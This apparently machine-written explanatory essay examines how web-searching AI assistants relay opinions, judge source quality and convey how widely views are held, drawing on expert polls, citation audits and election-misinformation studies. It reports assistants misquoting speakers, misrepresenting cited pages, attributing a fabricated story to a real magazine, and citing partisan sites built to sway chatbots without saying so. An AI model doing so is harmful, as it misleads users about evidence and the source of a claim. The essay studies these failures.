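# How AI assistants should signal the quality and representativeness of opinions they find

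## What an assistant passes on when it repeats an opinion

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web while composing an answer. On a question where people disagree, the answer may include a relayed opinion, which is someone else's view that the assistant found on a page and quotes or paraphrases. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) cites a Reuters Institute finding that 7% of online news consumers, and 15% of those under 25, already get news from AI assistants.

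When an assistant relays an opinion, the reader needs to know its source quality and its representativeness, which the opinion itself does not reveal. Source quality is how reliable the source is on the specific claim the assistant cites it for. Representativeness is how closely the view reflects the distribution of views in a stated group, called the reference population, such as climate scientists, economists or the adult public. An opinion can rate high on one and low on the other, since a distinguished professor may hold a view that hardly any colleague shares, and an anonymous forum post may state what nearly every specialist thinks.

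Suppose a user asks whether a carbon tax, a charge on the carbon in fuels, cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The assistant searches and finds a dissenting comment by Edward Lazear, an economist at Stanford, in a poll of economists whose responses the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago publishes. "This compares two ineffective approaches," Lazear wrote, adding that "no sufficient carbon tax is feasible worldwide". The assistant explains the case for the tax and then adds that one economist disagrees.

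### From the question to the citation

Claude searches the web when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it can draw on stable knowledge, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*. To search, it writes one or more queries. Google's *AI features and your website* describes a "query fan-out", in which the system issues multiple related searches across subtopics. The wording of a query affects what comes back. A search for economists who oppose carbon taxes will find some, but the results won't show how hard they were to find. The user's phrasing can also affect the results, though probably only slightly. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put debunked claims to four assistants, sometimes posing as a fact-checker and sometimes as someone who believed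 the claim. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility citations was 1.8% for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, with overlapping margins of error, while Perplexity's share was slightly lower for the believer.

The search engine then returns a ranked list. Anthropic lists four fields for each result: the page's address, its title, the date of the site's last update, and the content. No field gives the author's qualifications or the number of other experts who share the author's view, though the qualifications may appear in the content.

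The top of a ranked list is also a poor sample of opinion. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions (2026)* compared ordinary retrieval from a collection of texts with retrieval from a version enriched to represent opinions. With 20 items retrieved, the mix of sentiment in the ordinary results was 18–48% further from the mix in the whole collection than the mix in the enriched results was. Choosing results that differ in meaning does not reliably help, because opposing opinions on a topic often share most of their vocabulary. Even results that matched the collection exactly would show only what people had written in it, and a few prolific authors can fill a collection to which most experts on the subject contribute nothing.

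The model then reads what it found, though often not much of it. OpenAI lists three actions for its search tool: searching, opening a page and finding text within a page. A model can stop after searching and answer from snippets, the short extracts that come with search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of its search episodes. In one episode, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over the job five months earlier.

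Walters and colleagues also gave seven model configurations identical search results. When a model answered from snippets alone, its answer was out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. A further test suggests that skipping the page caused the errors, which this comparison alone cannot show. On 50 claims about sport, gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

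Those were questions of fact with a single current answer. With an opinion, a snippet can be accurate and still leave out most of what the reader needs. Lazear's two-sentence comment appears in a table with the responses of about forty economists, and quoting it alone omits all the others. Filtering could have the same result. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes code that filters the search results so that only relevant content reaches the model. If the code selects only the dissenting comment as relevant, the other responses are removed before the model starts to write.

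Summarising also removes signs of doubt. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured tentative language, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", in several systems' answers to 11,000 real search queries. It made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, answered from memory, 1.5% when the same model searched, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. The 40% drop within GPT-4o-mini is the better guide to the effect of search, because Google's summaries come from a different model. Words of certainty also became rarer when GPT-4o-mini searched, but they fell less steeply, from 1.0% to 0.7%.

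A summary can also understate or overstate how common a view is. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model represented people who placed themselves in a minority less well than it represented everyone else. An answer that quotes one supporter and one opponent overstates the minority view by giving it half the space. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition (2026)* offers a checklist for grading summaries that includes checks for dropped hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", and for claims by particular people or studies that are presented as a broader consensus.

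In Anthropic's tool, a citation gives the reader an address, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Lazear's whole 136-character comment would fit, but that would leave only 14 characters for the other economists. OpenAI's citations give the address, title and location of the source. A separate field lists every address the model consulted, which is often a longer list, so a reader who sees only the citations cannot tell what else the model found. Few readers check the sources anyway. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

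### What "one economist says" leaves open

After all these steps, the user has a short sentence and a link, but still doesn't know exactly what the economist said, how good the source is, how many qualified people agree, or how strong the evidence is.

On the first, Lazear said less than the assistant's sentence implies. A reader would naturally take "disagrees" to mean that he thinks fuel-economy rules are cheaper, but he did not write that. He called both approaches ineffective. Other comments in the same poll would be just as easy to distort. Jonathan Levin, also of Stanford, began with "In principle, yes" and then said that in practice a great deal would depend on design, so an assistant could quote part of his comment to support either side.

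An assistant can put quotation marks around words the speaker did not use. In a 2025 study by the EBU and BBC, journalists checked assistants' answers to news questions. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as describing "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Her words were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Another Perplexity answer repeated a claim about Tesla owners from a satirical column without indicating that the column was satire.

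Source quality is easier to judge in Lazear's case, since he was an economist at a leading university commenting on economics. But the sentence would have looked the same if the view had come from a blog. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU and BBC study, complained that assistants showed social media posts, think tanks and personal blogs beside established news organisations "without any indication of their differing credibility levels".

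The example is misleading about how many qualified people agree. The economists voted on whether taxing fuels for their carbon content would be "a less expensive way to reduce carbon-dioxide emissions" than "a collection of policies such as" fuel-economy requirements for automobiles. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reprinted the result for experiments on how readers judge agreement among experts. Of the economists who gave an opinion, 93% agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. On a panel of about forty, 2% is one person, so Lazear was in all likelihood the only member who voted against the statement.

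The same panel also voted on the claim that an increase in the federal minimum wage would make it "noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to ...". Of the panel, 38% agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed (the figures are rounded). One of those who disagreed wrote that the evidence "now pretty decisively shows no employment effect". An assistant could introduce both this comment and Lazear's with "one economist disagrees", although Lazear was the only dissenter on the carbon tax and more than a third of the panel disagreed on the minimum wage. Readers couldn't learn this difference from the quotations alone. Both votes were taken before Koehler's study appeared in January 2016, and they show what that panel thought then. A new poll would be needed to establish what economists think in 2026.

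How strong the evidence is for a view is a separate question from how many experts hold it. The economist who wrote so decisively about the minimum wage was on a panel where more than a quarter of those voting were undecided, so a confident quotation is a poor guide to how settled the research is. On the carbon tax, the argument for the majority's position is that a tax gives people a reason to find the cheapest ways to cut emissions. Lazear's objection, that no sufficient tax is feasible worldwide, does not address that argument about cost. A reader who had both arguments could see this without knowing the vote.

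Existing standards for assistants cover these questions unevenly. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit (2025)*, which the EBU and BBC published alongside their study, lists four components of a good answer to a news question: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sourcing. An assistant should quote speakers exactly, make clear who holds each opinion, and convey as much certainty as the matter warrants. The share of qualified people who hold a view is not one of the four. An assistant could quote Lazear exactly, name him, link to the page and still leave the user believing that economists are divided.

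### Grades of agreement

A handful of terms can supply the missing information, provided that the reader knows which group they describe.

- A fringe view is one that almost none of the relevant experts hold and that has no place in their live debate, either because it dropped out or because it never entered. The claim that vaccines cause autism is an example.
- A minority expert view has the support of a small share of the relevant experts, who still argue for it in their literature.
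- Opinion is split when no position has a majority.
- A majority view has more than half of the relevant experts behind it, but a substantial share of them disagree or are uncertain. A vote of 65% to 20%, with 15% uncertain, would fit.
- Expert consensus is agreement by a large majority of the people qualified to judge the question.

No fixed percentage separates a majority view from a consensus. For his high-consensus cases, Koehler looked for statements with about 90% agreement, and accepted one at 86%. He used four of the panel's statements in all.

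| Statement put to the panel | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions at lower cost than policies such as fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | Expert consensus |
| Letting taxi fares rise at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% | Expert consensus |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages in the US | 40% | 35% | 24% | Split |
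| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | Split |

The uncertain responses matter as much as the agreements and disagreements. On the minimum wage, an assistant could truthfully write that most of the panel did not agree with the statement, or that most did not disagree with it. Either sentence alone would wrongly suggest that a majority took one side.

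These grades describe how common a view is, not whether it is true. How common it is also depends on where and when someone measures it. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus? (2026)* used language models to map the literature on high-temperature superconductivity, in which materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The consensus about what causes the effect differed between families of materials and shifted over the years. The paper also cautions that citation patterns do not necessarily reflect scientific truth.

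Lazear's comment is harder to grade than the vote of 93% to 2% suggests. A poll cannot distinguish a fringe view from a minority expert view, because the difference depends partly on whether experts still debate the point in their literature. The panel also voted only on which policy costs less, not on whether a sufficient carbon tax is feasible worldwide. Lazear's comment was about feasibility, and many of the economists who voted against him on cost may have shared his doubts.

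## Source quality and how assistants handle it

Lazear's comment covers both economics and politics, and he is more reliable on the economics. As a Stanford economist, he is a good source on whether a carbon tax costs less than fuel-economy rules. His training gives him a smaller advantage in judging whether governments around the world would ever adopt a large enough tax, which is mostly a political question. An assistant that applied his credentials to the whole comment would overrate the part about feasibility.

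Source quality depends on the claim as well as the source. One can think of it as the share of the source's claims of the same kind, made in similar circumstances, that were right. Hardly anyone can calculate that share, so readers and assistants rely on what they can easily see, such as fame and popularity. Both are poor guides, since people are often famous for work on another subject, and a post can spread because it is surprising or funny.

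A high search ranking reflects both how well a page matches the query and how hard its owner worked to match it. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a group of sites of unknown origin that targeted important US House races. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 at least one of them ranked above Ballotpedia, an established reference site on American elections, on Google's first page of results.

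Source quality also doesn't settle whether a claim is true, since any source, reliable or not, can be right or wrong. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running in Michigan. When Huo asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, it put him first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Beacon. The Beacon may well describe McCann's plan accurately, but because it covers only him, it is no evidence that his plan is more detailed than his opponents'. His plan might still be the most detailed.

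### Choosing between experts without being one

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a layperson who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject directly. He described five kinds of evidence the layperson could still use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

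Much of an expert's argument is usually what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that only people trained in the field can assess it. A layperson watching two experts debate can still notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thought this gave the better debater some indirect support. But debating skill is different from knowledge, and experts found on the web may never have debated each other. The economists on the Chicago panel commented separately, so nobody replied to Lazear. An assistant may be able to assess a technical argument that its user cannot follow, but then the user has to trust the assistant's judgement as well as the expert's.

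Agreement from other experts adds little if they copied the first one. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Copying is easy to miss on the web. The Kalamazoo Beacon belonged to a group of 37 sites identified by VisionHeight, a digital security firm. Bot Mutiny reports that all 37 went up on the same day and that 36 were registered within eight minutes. If a user found praise for a candidate on two of these sites, both pieces would probably come from the same operator.

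Appraisals of competence include degrees, professional licences and the opinions of people who know the expert's work. They help separate a specialist from an impostor, but both sides of a real expert dispute usually have them. They also cover competence in a whole field, which may be much broader than the question. A layperson also needs some reason to trust whoever made them.

Outsiders can understand interests and biases more easily than technical arguments. If only one of two experts profits from their own conclusion, that is a reason to lean towards the other, though the expert who profits may still be right. But people can hide their interests, and Huo could not find out who ran the Michigan site. Both experts may also have something to gain, and a bias that a whole profession shares is hard to spot by comparing its members.

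Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence. A layperson cannot check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse but can see whether it happens at the predicted time. After several successful predictions, the layperson has good grounds to trust the astronomer on eclipses. Many claims never get such a clear test. For example, nobody can observe whether a carbon tax would have been cheaper, because governments cannot repeat a decade with a different policy. Even when predictions can be tested, someone has to record whether they were right.

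Search results include little of this evidence. They rarely show who paid for a page or how often its author has been wrong. To use Goldman's list, an assistant would have to run a second search for information about the source.

### Scoring sources in advance

Ratings save that work by scoring sources before anyone asks a question. NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, employs journalists who rate news sites from 0 to 100 using nine criteria, including whether a site corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and discloses its owner.

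Researchers often combine several ratings of a site into one score. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses PC1, short for "first principal component", which is the weighted mix of ratings by experts and members of the public that captures as much of the variation among sites as possible. PC1 runs from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

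PC1 covers 11,520 domains, but it usually gives a whole domain one score, even when the quality of its pages varies. Facebook's 0.407 applies to a hospital consultant's careful post as well as to a hoax. PC1 makes a few finer distinctions, such as scoring facebook.com/news separately at 0.833, but it cannot distinguish a newspaper's medical correspondent from its horoscope writer. Ratings also take time to produce, so a new site may have none.

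*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) rates sources by both the subject of the question, such as medicine, law or finance, and the type of publication, such as an official institution, a research paper or a blog. Its grid gives each of the 60 combinations a score from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as unsuitable. A personal blog may be acceptable for an everyday cooking question but unsuitable for a medical one. Ten specialists in each subject rated the combinations independently, and every score in the grid was less than two points from their consensus.

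Another grid scores how well the page's purpose matches what the user wants. A promotional page scores badly when the user asked a factual question. Seo and colleagues also measured fidelity, or how faithfully a sentence in the answer reflects the page it cites. Neither grid would detect an answer that drops a qualifier from a good source or reverses its meaning. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, classified the questions and pages and graded fidelity. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

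This approach comes closer to measuring source quality than a domain rating does, because the same page can pass for one question and fail for another. But it still grades only the type of publication and the broad subject, not the writer or the particular claim.

### A laureate, a practitioner and a clinic

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 for his work on chemical bonds, and later promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic found that the vitamin did not help cancer patients. An assistant that treated "Nobel laureate" as a mark of quality would have rated him as highly on cancer as on chemical bonds, even though his prize was for work in another field. Goldman's other kinds of evidence work better here, since an assistant could look for the opinion of cancer specialists and the results of trials.

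A heating engineer who explains on a forum why a certain boiler keeps failing presents the opposite problem. A domain rating for the forum would be low or missing, and a grid of publication types would place the post with other social media. Yet the engineer may have repaired hundreds of these boilers and be a better source on this fault than a newspaper. For a similar reason, Seo and colleagues took their test questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and chose communities where a good answer requires expert knowledge. The assistant cannot easily confirm that the poster is an engineer, but it can look for details that match the manufacturer's manual and for replies from other people in the trade. If it finds neither, it can still relay the post as an unverified account.

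A clinic that sells stem-cell injections for knee pain is an excellent source on what the injections cost but a poor one on whether they work. Its doctors may be well qualified, but they have a financial interest in recommending the injections. Domain ratings often miss such sources. Xu and colleagues found that most pages without a PC1 score were on social platforms or companies' own sites. The grid for purpose would catch the clinic's page if the user had asked a factual question and the classifier recognised the page as promotion. Assistants often cite interested parties, and companies were the source of 21% of the citations that Seo and colleagues examined.

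### What assistants cite on ordinary questions

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google placed an AI Overview, its machine-written summary, above the results for 7,583 of them. The sites cited in the overviews had an average PC1 score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the first page. That gap is roughly a quarter of the difference between the scores of Facebook and the New York Times. The cited sites scored higher on average in all 19 subject categories, although the difference could have been due to chance in three small categories.

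Aral and colleagues had earlier concluded the opposite, that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search. They sorted sites into broad classes, which Xu and colleagues argue can put a rigorous newsroom and a partisan outlet together. They also used a fixed set of queries and older snapshots of Google, so the results could differ because of Xu and colleagues' finer scale, the different queries or improvements at Google.

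The average also provides little evidence about contested opinions, because half of the searches were about sport, while politics made up 4% and health 0.5%. About 40% of the cited pages and half of the first-page results had no score. The five sites that the overviews cited most often included YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results, so a user who looks through those results does not see all the material behind the summary.

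Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. This share was largely unrelated to the quality of the sources. Most of the unsupported claims were missing from the pages, but the pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, though its source said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

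Seo and colleagues put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models from five companies. Of the 761,495 citations they could check, 27.1% were to a type of source unsuitable for the subject, and 30.6% misrepresented the cited page. For most of the models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high in subjects that affect people's health, money or safety as in other subjects.

Choosing unsuitable sources and misrepresenting sources seldom had the same cause. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented 42.3% of the pages it cited. A Claude Haiku model chose unsuitable sources for 30.1% of its citations and misrepresented 12.3% of the pages. A check for one problem can therefore miss the other. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide to what either company offers now.

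The two studies' misrepresentation rates, 11.0% and 30.6%, are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages an overview cited, so a claim passed if any of them supported it. Seo and colleagues compared each sentence only with the page it cited. A sentence that cited the wrong page but was supported by another cited page would pass the first test and fail the second.

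Differences between companies accounted for 88–96% of the variation in citation quality that Seo and colleagues measured. The researchers suggest that the search system matters more than the model, because models from the same company cited similar types of sources. That is plausible, but the companies also differ in how they train and instruct their models, and five companies are too few to separate these causes. The researchers also could not retrieve about 40% of the cited addresses. Forums were over-represented among the missing pages, so the true share of sources that their grid would rate unsuitable is probably higher. Some of those forum posts would have been like the heating engineer's.

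Vykopal and colleagues found better results when they compared four chat assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation. Perplexity had the most credible sources, and even GPT-4o drew fewer than 3% of its citations from low-credibility sites. The standards differ, however. Many company pages and personal blogs have no reputation for falsehood but are still the wrong place to get medical advice.

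*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimated that about 16% of cited sources were AI-generated pages. Such a page may be accurate, but it can repeat an opinion that no person has held. In that case, there is no one to whom Goldman's questions about credentials and track records apply.

### Partisan sites in election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard tested how seven chatbots handled partisan websites that pose as local newspapers, which journalists call "pink slime" sites. Politico's magazine published the audit on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one such site. Only one of those 81 identified a cited site as partisan.

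The first of these figures, 48.2%, measures how often chatbots used these sites when the sites had something relevant to offer, because NewsGuard built its questions from the sites' own coverage. For example, if one of the sites has a story about a candidate's vote on a fishing bill, a question about that vote will match the story closely. If no newspaper covered the vote, a search may return little else. To estimate how often voters encountered these sites, NewsGuard would have needed a sample of the questions that voters really ask, and the rate would almost certainly have been lower.

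NewsGuard's choice of questions matters much less for the other figure. Whatever led a chatbot to cite a partisan site, it could have identified the site as partisan, but chatbots did so only once in 81 opportunities. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If chatbots normally disclosed this one time in ten, 81 independent answers would contain one disclosure or none only about 0.2% of the time. The answers were not fully independent, since each chatbot gave many of them, but one disclosure is still far below the eight or so expected at that rate.

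The count does not explain why the chatbots did not mention that the sites were partisan. They may not have had that information, since a search result has no field for political funding, or they may have had it and left it out. A company could fix the first problem by giving the model data on who owns each site, and the second by training or instructing it to pass such information on. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest here, as Novaknown points out, because it sells labels rating the reliability of news sources. That is a reason to look closely at how it chose its questions, but it does not make the count of disclosures wrong.

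A month later, Huo looked at a different set of sites and got a similar result for ChatGPT. She put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Gemini never cited it, but declined to answer seven questions. Huo asked each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. But after OpenAI responded to her findings, she asked one question five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time.

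The sites went up on 15 September, and within six weeks ChatGPT was citing them heavily. A list of ratings from the summer could not have included them. Their operators had also made the sites easy for AI systems to use by explicitly allowing AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and by writing many articles as questions and answers. Huo's test could not show how much these measures helped. Gemini's result suggests that a company can keep such sites out. Google attributed that result to the ranking systems that block spam in its search engine, though those systems had let at least one of the sites through earlier in the month, before Google took action.

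One man controls another site, the Ballot Brief, which he built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. Reporters at the Washington Post tested how often chatbots cited it, and *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes their results. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but in the second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. An assistant that does well in one audit may therefore do worse in the next.

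A broader study by Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed for some other reason. The combined figure doesn't show how often that reason was a poor source, and it would count an answer with one weak citation the same as an answer that was wrong throughout.

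### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did much better in a test that NewsGuard ran with NPR, the American public broadcaster, in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question about each story and a leading one that assumed it was true. In one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, for a total of 180 answers.

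NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a success only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed the story or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots corrected the question about the monastery. They also left false stories completely unchallenged less often than search engines, which were counted as doing so when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The summaries at the top of search pages were less reliable. Google's rejected the false stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's mostly did not. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

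This seems to conflict with a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. It found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses to questions about global conflicts, as AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports. But the two studies measured different things. An answer that cites Russian state media to explain where a false story came from would raise the think tank's figure but count as a success in NPR's test. In that test, however, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled it, or there may have been fewer good sources on the harder questions.

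A shortage of good sources would also help explain why chatbots did so much better on propaganda than on the midterms. Major news organisations report on the shelling of a famous monastery, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story in the test. A candidate for a city council may get no coverage beyond a partisan site. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Lawfare describes a case that fits this pattern, in which a Russian campaign spread corruption stories naming particular luxury properties, including a hotel and casino in Cyprus. When NewsGuard tested ten leading models on the stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

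The tasks also differed in how much fact-checking could help. An assistant can use other sources to correct a false story, but a partisan site can promote a candidate using only true statements, by leaving out the opponents. An assistant that checked every statement on such a site against the public record would find no errors, but its user would still need to know who chose the statements.

### Choosing a source and describing it

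An assistant can choose good sources but fail to tell the user about them, or the reverse. In the propaganda test, the researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts" and did not come from audited data. The available sources were poor, but the user learned what they were. ChatGPT also used a poor source when it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, but it gave the name without explaining what the Beacon was.

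Describing a source wrongly can do more harm than not describing it at all. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published the story. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine, so the answer made a fabrication look like the work of an established publication. Meta AI did say that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they do enough when readers must scroll past repeated disinformation to reach them.

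Most of the audits assess only which sources a chatbot chooses or whether its answer reports them faithfully. NewsGuard's midterm audit is unusual in counting how often the chatbots described the sources they cited. Such descriptions matter most when no good source exists. An assistant that refuses to use partisan sources may then have nothing to offer on a local race, but one that describes its sources can still report a candidate's account of a plan and say that it comes from the candidate.

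OpenAI told Huo that ChatGPT cites a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements". That relies heavily on the user's judgement. The Columbia Journalism Review published a study of partisan local news sites in which some readers had a favourable first impression, typically because of superficial features like a clean design or the lack of a paywall, while others noticed problems at once. Most participants had a negative impression by the end, but the drawbacks they mentioned most often were ones they had noticed on repeat visits, such as a homepage that was not updated. People who read an assistant's answer rarely visit the sites it cites even once.

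The assistant is in a better position to check. Every site in the network that Huo investigated had a plain-text file listing its articles, which the operators had apparently put there for AI systems to read. ChatGPT could have opened the Kalamazoo Beacon's file and found that the whole site was about one candidate.

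## Representativeness, or how widely a view is held and among whom

Lazear's view of the carbon tax was rare among the economists on the Chicago panel, but it may have been common among American voters.

A claim about how representative a view is needs a reference population. "Many people think so" is of little use until the reader knows which people the assistant means and what they were asked.

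### One question, three answers

Most people behave as though eating meat is morally permissible in ordinary circumstances, but academic philosophers are split. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat and other animal products is permissible, while 45% accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism.

A count of web pages would probably give a third answer. Most pages about meat are recipes and menus, which take no position. Pages that argue about eating meat probably lean against it, because people who see nothing wrong with it rarely write essays on the subject. An assistant that read twenty of those essays and wrote "most people think eating meat is wrong" would be mistaking the share of essays that express a view for the share of people who hold it.

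Experts can also disagree with specialists in their own field. In the same survey, 67% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% of those who chose one of the two were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. An assistant that reported only the majority view among all philosophers, or only the one among these specialists, would mislead its user.

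It isn't obvious which of the two groups is the better guide. The specialists know the arguments better, but many of them may have chosen the subject because of their religious beliefs, and the survey could not show which of these explains the difference between the groups. In such a case, the assistant can give both figures and explain this uncertainty.

The claim usually suggests which population's views are relevant. Economists are the natural group for the cost of a carbon tax, and political scientists are a better one for whether governments would adopt it. If the question is what a government ought to value, the adult public is a good candidate for the reference population, since it is doubtful that anyone is an expert on that.

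### Panels and surveys

The fastest way to learn what experts think is to keep a panel of them to poll. The Clark Center polls three panels of economists, senior faculty at "the most elite research universities" in the United States and Europe, according to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*. When the Biden administration announced that workers at firms with more than 100 employees would have to be vaccinated or regularly tested, the Center gave its US panel a statement about the likely economic impact. Members reported how strongly they agreed with it and how confident they were, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page.

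The main weakness of a panel is that somebody chose its members. This one leaves out younger economists, economists at less famous universities and nearly everyone who works for a bank or a finance ministry. If elite academics differ from the rest of the profession on some question, the Center cannot detect it by polling this panel, even repeatedly.

Wording can also create or hide disagreement. The panel voted on a statement that compulsory climate disclosures would lead companies to reduce their climate impact "significantly". Two economists who expected the same modest reduction could have voted differently because they disagreed about what that word meant. Since September 2022, the Clark Center has used only two terms for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, and "measurable" concerns whether the effect's direction is clear.

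A survey can reach far more people than a panel. PhilPapers' *Target Population* defines the group for the 2020 survey as 7,685 philosophers. In six mainly English-speaking countries, the group includes regular faculty in philosophy departments with at least four members. Elsewhere, it includes only philosophers who publish in English, so it leaves out a Brazilian philosopher who writes only in Portuguese. The survey's figures therefore describe a broad group of philosophers, but not philosophers worldwide.

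Non-response is the bigger problem. Only 1,785 of the 7,685 people in the target group (23%) completed the survey, and they were not representative of it. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology made up about one and a half times as large a share of respondents as of the target group, and women only about three-quarters as large a share.

The survey's organisers reweighted the answers to correct for gender and specialism. Most results moved by less than three percentage points, but the share of philosophers who considered true contradictions impossible fell from 54% to 45%. Reweighting works only for traits that the organisers can observe. If philosophers with firm opinions were more willing to answer at least 50 questions, the survey would overstate how firm philosophers' opinions are, and correcting for gender would not help.

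The questions also affect the results. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, accept a common complaint that the survey's answer options often overlapped and did not cover every view. The order of two questions can also matter. One question asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five, and another asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to save the five. Among philosophers who chose one of the two main answers, support for diverting the trolley was 89% in one order and 78% in the other. The organisers found few other order effects, so this one calls for caution about small differences but does not discredit the survey.

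### Counts of papers and assessment reports

Researchers can also measure expert opinion by reading what experts have published. The best-known example is *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013), the source of the claim that 97% of climate scientists agree about global warming. The team collected 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011 that matched the phrases "global warming" or "global climate change". Two raters independently classified each abstract without seeing the authors' names or the journal.

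The raters found that 66.4% of the abstracts took no position on whether humans cause global warming, 32.6% endorsed the idea, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% figure counts only the roughly 4,000 abstracts that took a position, of which 97.1% endorsed human causation.

The 97% is a share of abstracts, not of scientists. Someone who published ten relevant papers could count ten times, while a climate scientist whose abstracts never mentioned the cause of warming did not count. The researchers also counted authors and got a similar result, with 98.4% of the scientists whose abstracts took a position endorsing human causation.

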